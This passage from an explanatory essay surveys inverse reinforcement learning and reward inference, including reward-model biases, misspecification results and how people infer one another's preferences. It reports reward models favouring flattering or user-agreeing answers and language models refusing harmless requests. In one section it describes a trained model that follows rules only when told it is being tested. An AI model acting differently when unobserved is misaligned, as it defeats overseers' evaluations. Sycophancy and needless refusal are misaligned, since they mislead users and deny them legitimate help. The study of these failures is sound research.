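- Accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
- When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise got right, the model sided with the user between 24 and 63 percent of the time.
- Scores rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

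In the paper on factored representations, a standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points when some answers, good and bad alike, began with an irrelevant string of words. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than chance on the hardest questions when style is controlled for.

Some of these cues are already in the comparisons. *UNMASK* (2026) searched labeled answers for surface patterns that predict which one was chosen. In math, answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were chosen 86 percent of the time, and the phrase multiplied the odds of being chosen by 22.7. The names of the school houses in Harry Potter also predicted which answer was chosen, with an odds ratio of 3.6. These names are nearly as irrelevant as a bus number, and *UNMASK* attributes the pattern to noise in the labels for one topic.

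It is not always clear whether a cue is irrelevant. People may favor confident answers because they like confidence or because they mistake it for knowledge, and they would make the same comparisons either way. Fein and colleagues settle this by stipulating that length should make no difference when correctness is the same. That is sensible for math, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is harder to state for a poem or a letter of condolence.

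### Reconstructing a language model's reward

IRL can also start from the trained language model and infer what its training rewarded. Researchers can check the result because they can train the model on a reward they know. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, did this with five known reward models and compared the answers of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, before and after training. They assumed that training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Rearranging gives

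R(x, y) = β ln[π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x,

where y is the answer and β measures how strongly training held the model to its old behavior.

This is nearly a restating reward, because it rewards the model for writing whatever training made it more likely to write. Yet the rewards that Beigi and colleagues recovered this way ranked answers much as the true rewards did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. The method works because the assumption about the planner is roughly true here, since the standard training objective has exactly this formula as its solution. Nobody has such a formula for how Nora's desires lead to her drinks.

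They then split the recovered reward into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any answer. They looked for features that were unusually active in answers people had already identified as bad, and found 22 linked to padding, such as restating a point, and 19 linked to excessive caution, such as stock refusals. Penalizing the caution features and retraining cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behavior, so people still decide which parts of the reward are flaws.

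An inferred reward can make better predictions and still be further from the true reward. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to avoid toxic text and inferred the reward with extra weight on comparisons that the inferred reward got wrong or scored as close. The version that identified such cases without outside labels classified answers best, scoring 0.80 against 0.76 for the standard method. But its distance from the true reward was 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the standard method. (The paper's text says this version came closest to the true reward, but its table contradicts this.) A version that used true labels to find the failures came closer than the standard method, at 0.63.

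*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. It proposes a test in which irrelevant keywords are inserted, and the reward model's uncertainty should rise if the model is sound but stay low if it relies on a shortcut. The paper also treats a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, but that inference is less reliable. If two features always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, however many comparisons there are. The paper approximates the distribution with a separate bell curve for each weight, and those curves narrow as data accumulate even though the split between the two features remains just as uncertain.

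### Which remedies would work against a contrived reward?

An accidental dependence, like the Reacher robot's reward for speed, is a mistake that leads to wrong predictions in some situations. The theorems concern explanations that someone constructs to fit a person's behavior. Watching the person for longer can't rule out a reward that restates the behavior or a perverse planner.

| Remedy | Against accidental dependence | Against contrived functions |
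|---|---|---|
| More varied data | Works where the features come apart | Refutes the bus clause, but not a restating reward or a perverse planner |
| Changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed | Finds any cue that someone thinks to test | Finds a clause only if someone suspects it |
| Asking which features matter | Works if the person knows and can say | Can exclude all of them if we trust the answers |
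| Sparsity (using few features) | Removes weak cues, but may keep a strong irrelevant one | Excludes long lists of exceptions, but not a perverse planner |

The Reacher results show that more data helps only if it differs from the data already collected. Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the robot close to situations in the recordings by penalizing it for leaving them, but it performed even worse because the penalty gave it something else to exploit.

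Researchers can also intervene on the reward model. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between the model's internal activity on padded and unpadded answers, and subtracted that direction from its activity on every answer. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar corrections worked for hedging and for an answer's position in a list, and none of them lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by more than a point. The approach failed for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without harmful side effects, such as reducing agreement with correct ones.

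In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a second network to infer the prompt's intent from an answer. They use its errors to steer the reward model toward content that depends on the prompt, so they don't have to list bad cues one at a time. The second network picked shorter and less flattering answers with 87.7 percent accuracy. This method should weaken any cue that is the same for every prompt, such as length, but an exception based on the prompt itself could survive.

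Sparsity can favor the wrong explanation when the irrelevant feature is easier to express. The stillness of the water is a single number, while being at the goal requires comparing two positions. Sparsity also depends on the list of features, since a reward for coftea uses only one feature if coftea is on the list.

Asking the person what she wants helps most in ruling out contrived utility functions, because her answer is a different kind of evidence from her choices. Someone could still defend a reward function that only restates her behavior by treating her answer as more behavior to restate. To reject that defense, we have to assume that people usually report their wishes sincerely and with some accuracy.

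### When the strange condition is real

A filter that rejects explanations with odd conditions can also reject the correct one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls a model *evaluation-aware* if its behavior depends on signals associated with being tested. He trained a small language model that complied with its instructions when the prompt said it was a test, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied it.

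"The model follows the rules unless nobody is testing it" has the same form as "She prefers tea unless the bus number is divisible by seven". If every observation comes from a recognizable test, this explanation and the shorter "The model follows the rules" fit equally well. A simplicity prior would then favor the shorter one even if it were wrong, and more tests of the same kind could not correct the mistake. A model could follow the rules only when tested without any scheming, if it had learned habits that apply only to prompts that look like tests. Santos-Grueiro points out that behavior within the tests cannot distinguish these possibilities, and argues that an evaluator would need other information, such as what happens inside the model.

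## Where could the missing assumptions about human error come from?

Behavior alone can't show both what people want and how they err, so an observer has to get an account of human error from another source. Researchers have written such accounts by hand from the psychology of bias, trained neural networks to learn them, studied how people judge one another, and examined the agent's internal workings. These sources help in simple cases, but each still requires someone to decide what counts as a mistake.

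### Which choices should count?

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to work out what makes people better off. The traditional method, revealed preference, assumes that people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but note that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

More data on choices won't supply the missing assumptions about human error. Kőszegi and Rabin can call a gambler's bets on tails a mistake only because they assume that how much she values money doesn't depend on past coin flips, and none of her bets could confirm that assumption.

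B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to assume less. They describe each choice by the options and the conditions in which the person chose, such as the time of day or the order of the menu. One option counts as better for her than another if she never, under any conditions, chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Nora makes tea when rested and coffee when half asleep, and never drinks water when she could have tea. By this rule tea is better for her than water, but the rule doesn't rank tea and coffee.

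To rank tea and coffee for Nora, an economist has to discard some of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if other evidence shows that she misunderstood her options. In their example, American visitors to Britain look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. They didn't know the car was coming, so stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. If Nora reached for the coffee without looking at the label, we could discard that choice for the same reason. But this assumes that not looking disqualifies a choice, and that her remaining choices are good for her. The second assumption is wrong for the perverse Nora, who loathes tea and knowingly makes it.

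### Writing the biases into the model

An observer can learn from bad choices by modeling the bias behind them, instead of discarding them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over later ones. In a simple version, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 now. Yet she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23. On the 30th day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

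Their main case is a walk to lunch. Alice sets off along the shortest road to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. The same chain has an identical shop nearer to where she started. To see how hyperbolic discounting explains this, suppose a donut is worth 6 to her and lunch at the café is worth 10, and count the delay in steps. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Option | Value at the start | Value one step from the second donut shop |
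|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 6/10 = 0.60 (9 steps) | Far behind her |
| Second donut shop | 6/11 = 0.55 (10 steps) | 6/2 = 3.00 |
| Café by the short road | 10/13 = 0.77 (12 steps) | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| Café by the long road | 10/15 = 0.67 (14 steps) | Far behind her |

Alice heads for the café because it has the highest value at the start. She is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee how tempting a donut will be from one step away. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*, so she predicts her own later choices correctly. She knows the short road would end in a donut, so she takes the long road.

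An observer who knows about this bias can work backward from Alice's walk. If a donut is worth 6 to her, the café must be worth more than 7.8, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and less than 12, or she would have resisted the second shop. So he can conclude that she values the café more, even though she ate a donut. If he ignored the bias, he could explain the donut by assuming she likes donuts, but he would have to attribute her walk past the nearer shop to chance. Inference with Evans and colleagues' model gives the same two possibilities, that Alice is naive or that her choices are very noisy.

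Beth may also have taken the long road because it passes a noodle shop. The shop is closed, but if she thought it was open, she may have been going there and settled for the café. The method assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs and discounting, and updates these probabilities together. It can therefore learn how the three are connected without picking one explanation. For example, if Beth was confident that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles.

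Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's. They showed 50 people an agent who ate donuts on two occasions and went to the café on a third. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without the bias would infer a preference for donuts. Fifty-four percent of the people also thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so we can't be sure that most people would. Stronger support came from 120 people who had already watched the agent walk to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of what the agent did next.

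This method can find only the biases that somebody has included. Skalse and Abate cite later work that adds sensitivity to risk. They also cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models from psychology and found that a wrong model of the person's biases can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model gets better.

### When the model of error is wrong

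No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters which mistakes in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an observer with unlimited data who assumes one planner when the person has another. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

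Their results depend on a distinction between two planners, both of which researchers describe as noisily rational. A *Boltzmann* planner values each action as if it will choose perfectly afterwards. A *maximum entropy* planner allows for its own later randomness and places some value on having options.

| Planner the observer assumes | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking |
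|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong level of randomness |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong level of randomness, and others that are hard to describe | Only a wrong level of randomness |

The Boltzmann model is the most forgiving, but an observer who uses it can correctly infer which option is better and still be wrong about how much better it is. Suppose Nora picks the worse option one time in five, however much is at stake. Each day she chooses between tea and coffee, and decides whether to take a medicine. Tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee, and taking the medicine is worth 100 more than skipping it. A Boltzmann observer sees her choose well 80 percent of the time in both cases, so he correctly infers that she is best off with tea and the medicine, but wrongly infers that both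 choices matter equally. An assistant who relied on his estimates and could prevent only one of her mistakes would have no reason to prioritize the medicine.

Confusing the two noisy planners can be worse. Suppose one café sells a single drink that Nora values at 1, and another sells five drinks that she values at 0.8 each. A Boltzmann planner would go to the first more often. A maximum entropy planner, with its randomness set to 1 and no discounting, would go to the second about 80 percent of the time, because having five options adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to that café's value. An observer who mistook this planner for a Boltzmann planner would conclude that the second café had the better drinks.

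None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead, unless the environment is trivial. Skalse and Abate found the result about discount factors surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The result follows from potential shaping, which moves reward from one moment to another without changing which policy is best. The added rewards cancel out only at the discount factor they were designed for.

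For example, Nora can turn left to the café or right to the park, and she stays wherever she arrives. Her discount factor is 0.91, but the observer thinks it is 0.90.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 90 |
| Each step in the café | 2 | −8 |
| Turning right | 0 | 0 |
| Each step in the park | 1 | 1 |
| Totals for left and right at 0.90 | 18 and 9 | 18 and 9 |
| Totals for left and right at 0.91 | 20.2 and 10.1 | 9.1 and 10.1 |

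At 0.90 the two rewards give identical totals, so the observer can't tell them apart on these roads. At the true value of 0.91, the shaped reward makes the park the better choice, so an error of 0.01 is enough to reverse what Nora seems to want.

Skalse and Abate wrote in their 2023 paper that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to similar policies. The example shows that this isn't true of every reward that fits the behavior. It relies on large payments that almost cancel, so a method that penalizes large rewards would avoid it. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the coffee jar was empty, the observer learns nothing about Nora's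 tastes from seeing her drink tea. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found such errors catastrophic in some cases.

### Learning how people err

A neural network might learn from examples how a person errs, so that nobody has to list the biases in advance. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a *differentiable planner*, a network that turns a reward into a policy and can be adjusted in small steps to match a person's behavior.

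Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an early version of the study, describe two assumptions it used to get around their theorem that any reward fits any policy. The first was that the planner is close to noisily rational, so training started from a noisily rational planner. The second was that the network can learn the planner from tasks where the observer already knows the reward. For example, if we paid Nora to make tea and she still made coffee one time in five, we could learn how often she slips, then use that to interpret the drinks she makes for herself. This would also expose a perverse planner, who would mostly make coffee when paid for tea. But we have to assume that she wants the money and that she errs the same way when nobody is paying her.

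Learning the planner led to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

An observer who can't describe people's errors may still be able to say how large they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy, and keep every reward under which nobody exceeds their own limit.

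Suppose there are three roads to work, A, B and C. One driver takes road A, which is at most 1 point worse than the best road. Another takes road B, which is at most 3 points worse. A, B and C could be worth 5, 3 and 6 points under these limits, so C may be the best road even though neither driver takes it. If C were worth 9 and A were worth 5, the first driver would be 4 points short, so an observer can exclude those values. An observer who instead assumed that both drivers were noisily rational would conclude that C was the worst road, because neither driver uses it.

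Each new person can only remove rewards from the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the best policy optimal even if everybody performs badly, as long as people's different strengths cover enough of the task. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about a different portal and ignored the rest. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 would be ideal:

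| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each person's shortfall | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved, because most of the demonstrators walked past any given portal. The researchers got a similar result with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The reward from their method ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for maximum entropy IRL.

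The limits replace the model of the planner, but they don't come from behavior either. If someone sets a limit too low, the method may discard the true reward. If nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, which requires another way to recognize good performance. A reward that is the same for everything satisfies any limits, because nobody can fall short under it. To avoid choosing that one, the method searches for the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known or assumed to be much worse.

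### How people read one another

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, usually from far less evidence than a machine would need. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people do this by reasoning backward from a model of how others choose. In the model, a bag of candy has the total value of its pieces, and the chooser is noisily rational.

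In a simplified version, each candy has a 60 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 40 percent chance of being worth 2, so its average value is 1.4. If someone takes candy X over candy A, the estimate of X's value rises to 1.51. If they pass up both A and B for X, it rises to 1.56. If every bag contains X, their choice gives no information about X's value, and the estimate stays at 1.4.

The researchers asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices. Some students ranked choices between bags of candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked candy X. Others ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how strongly each suggested that the chooser tolerated shock X well. The model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

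People may instead follow rules of thumb, such as counting the items someone gave up. For candy, a formula with ten such features didn't fit the students' answers as well as the model did, even though the researchers fitted the formula to those answers and the model had no fitted parameters. For shocks, a formula with only two features did better than the model. The evidence that people reason backward from a model of choice is therefore much stronger for things people like than for things they want to avoid.

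In another experiment, 30 people judged that choosing X several times from the same options shows a stronger liking for it than choosing it once. Repeated choices would add no evidence if people always chose what they liked best, so the participants seem to expect some randomness in others' choices, as most IRL researchers do.

Jern and colleagues also point out a weakness in this kind of model. In their example, a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and she drives. If a blue bus also runs on the same route and she still drives, the model infers that she likes driving even more, because she has turned down two alternatives, even though the buses are the same to her. An observer who assumes noisy rationality therefore still has to know which differences between options matter to the person, or an irrelevant one like color will affect what he infers.

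*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that children recognize by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. *The Child as Econometrician* assumes that children expect people to pick what they value most, and uses this assumption to explain several findings about how children learn other people's preferences.

People also use evidence beyond the choice itself, such as how long someone takes to decide, which Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) studied in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*. A quicker choice suggests a stronger preference, which is useful because a single choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. But timing is still behavior, and we can only interpret it by assuming that people hesitate when their options are close in value. A different planner might hesitate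 over whatever mattered most to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from watching behavior, because they often agree about what others want. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so without these assumptions, people who watch the same behavior could reach any conclusion about the goals behind it.

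This seems to explain the agreement, but it doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. If everyone interprets others by imagining themselves in the same position, they may agree and all be wrong about someone unusual. Agreement also has limits, as the differences between American and Indian observers showed. Still, if an assistant is meant to treat people's mistakes roughly as people would, the shared assumptions are a good place to start.

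### Could a few labeled examples be enough?

If people share these assumptions, we might teach them to a machine by labeling examples. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how this would go. The labels might include "this is a bias" for a case where an irrelevant number changed what someone would pay, or a general statement such as "people are at least weakly rational".

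Psychology papers and novels contain a lot of information about people's goals and mistakes, but a machine can treat them as just behavior, much as a listener might treat a dishonest politician's speech as an attempt to win votes rather than as a source of facts. On the optimistic view, a few labels would give the machine a rough idea of what a preference is, and it could then start to learn from what these and other texts say.

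On the pessimistic view, a few labeled examples can't teach a machine to tell biases from preferences. Armstrong argues that the influence of an irrelevant number on a price is formally very close to a taste. Nora might pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, just as she might when hungry. But hindsight bias is nothing like a taste. If some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, a machine could classify every labeled example correctly and still get the next case wrong. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the labels wouldn't determine the right answer.

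Telling the machine to copy the part of the human mind that interprets other people would raise the same difficulty, because the machine would first have to separate that part from the rest of the brain.

The optimistic view seems more plausible for everyday cases. Merker and colleagues' robot, for example, already used a language model to judge which objects on a table a typical person would care about. The pessimistic view is harder to dismiss where people disagree about what counts as a bias, as they do about Allais's gambles.

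A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may eat donuts every day but disapprove of doing so. If her preferences are the same when she acts and when she judges, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels we need, but as the commenter acknowledged, we would still need some. Approval can be biased too, and the comparison doesn't show whether her eating or her disapproval is the mistake.

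### Looking inside Alice's head

A poker hand illustrates what an observer could learn from how someone reaches a decision. *Poker example* credits the case to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice, a different person from the Alice of the donut shop, holds four tens in the last round, and only one pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her. Bob has raised and seems very confident. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold, which means giving up the hand.

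She may want to win money. Or she may want to lose to Bob, because she hopes to take him home and thinks that winning would put him in a good mood. She may also judge her chances by her own excellent cards or by Bob's confidence. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* writes her decision as a short program. It calculates

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂,

where h₁ estimates her chance of winning from the cards, h₂ is supposed to estimate it from Bob's behavior, and a sets how much weight each gets. One version of the program calls if P is above 0.5. The other calls if P is below 0.5. Suppose h₁ is 0.98 and h₂ is 0.30:

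| Alice calls if P is | She relies on | P | Action | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Her cards (a = 1) | 0.98 | Call | She expects to win and wants to |
| Above 0.5 | Bob's manner (a = 0) | 0.30 | Fold | She expects to lose and wants to save money |
| Below 0.5 | Her cards (a = 1) | 0.98 | Fold | She expects to win and wants Bob to |
| Below 0.5 | Bob's manner (a = 0) | 0.30 | Call | She expects to lose and wants to |

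The first and last versions of Alice make the same call for opposite reasons. Watching her play other hands might help, but she could have played to win earlier so that Bob would enjoy his final victory more. Asking her might not help either, because people often lie about poker and attraction. An observer who could read the program would see whether she relies on the cards and whether she calls when P is high or low.

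However, he would also have to know what the variables mean. h₁ is fairly clear, because it rises as her cards improve. We know only that h₂ depends on how confident Bob appears. We have assumed that Alice takes his confidence as a sign of good cards. If she thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer, she takes his confidence as a sign of bad cards, and what we took for an estimate of her chance of winning tracks her chance of losing. The second Alice in the table would then be folding a hand she expects to win because she wants to lose to Bob.

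The post suggests looking at how h₂ changes. If Alice corrects h₂ whenever Bob reveals his cards, so that it predicts the winner better next time, then h₂ is probably an estimate of who will win. This interpretation would be more plausible if h₂ also took her own cards into account and rose when they improved.

Learning isn't a perfect test, because people can learn badly. In the party game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" and Alice has to guess which word he means. She picks "New York" over "dolphin", and her model of how Bob connects words gets worse with every round. Suppose this model is part of a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him. Then it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing than to relabel it as a model of what Bob *doesn't* mean and conclude that she is trying to lose. Lewis similarly interpreted a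 faulty calculator by what the same state means in working ones, although here the evidence comes from the rest of Alice's mind.

Examining Alice's brain is the most promising way to exclude the contrived explanations, because each would have to correspond to something in her head. If she had a perverse planner, for example, we should be able to find a process that works out what she wants and then steers away from it. But we can recognize such a process only if we already have some idea of how beliefs and desires work. In a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say it wouldn't, unless we also had a way to translate brain states into beliefs, preferences and biases.

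Armstrong's research agenda would build a utility function from what goes on inside a person. As *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes it, the agenda starts with *partial preferences*, simple judgments that one thing is better than another. Each belongs to the mental model the person was using at the time. The procedure sorts these judgments by level and combines them from the top down into a utility function over whole histories of the world. Nora's wish not to crave coffee could therefore affect how much weight her craving gets.

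A utility function over histories can restate any behavior, but this one would have to come from comparisons Nora actually makes. The number on a bus would matter only if she had buses in mind when she compared tea with coffee. To check that, the observer would need to know what her mental models represent, which is the same difficulty he had with h₂.
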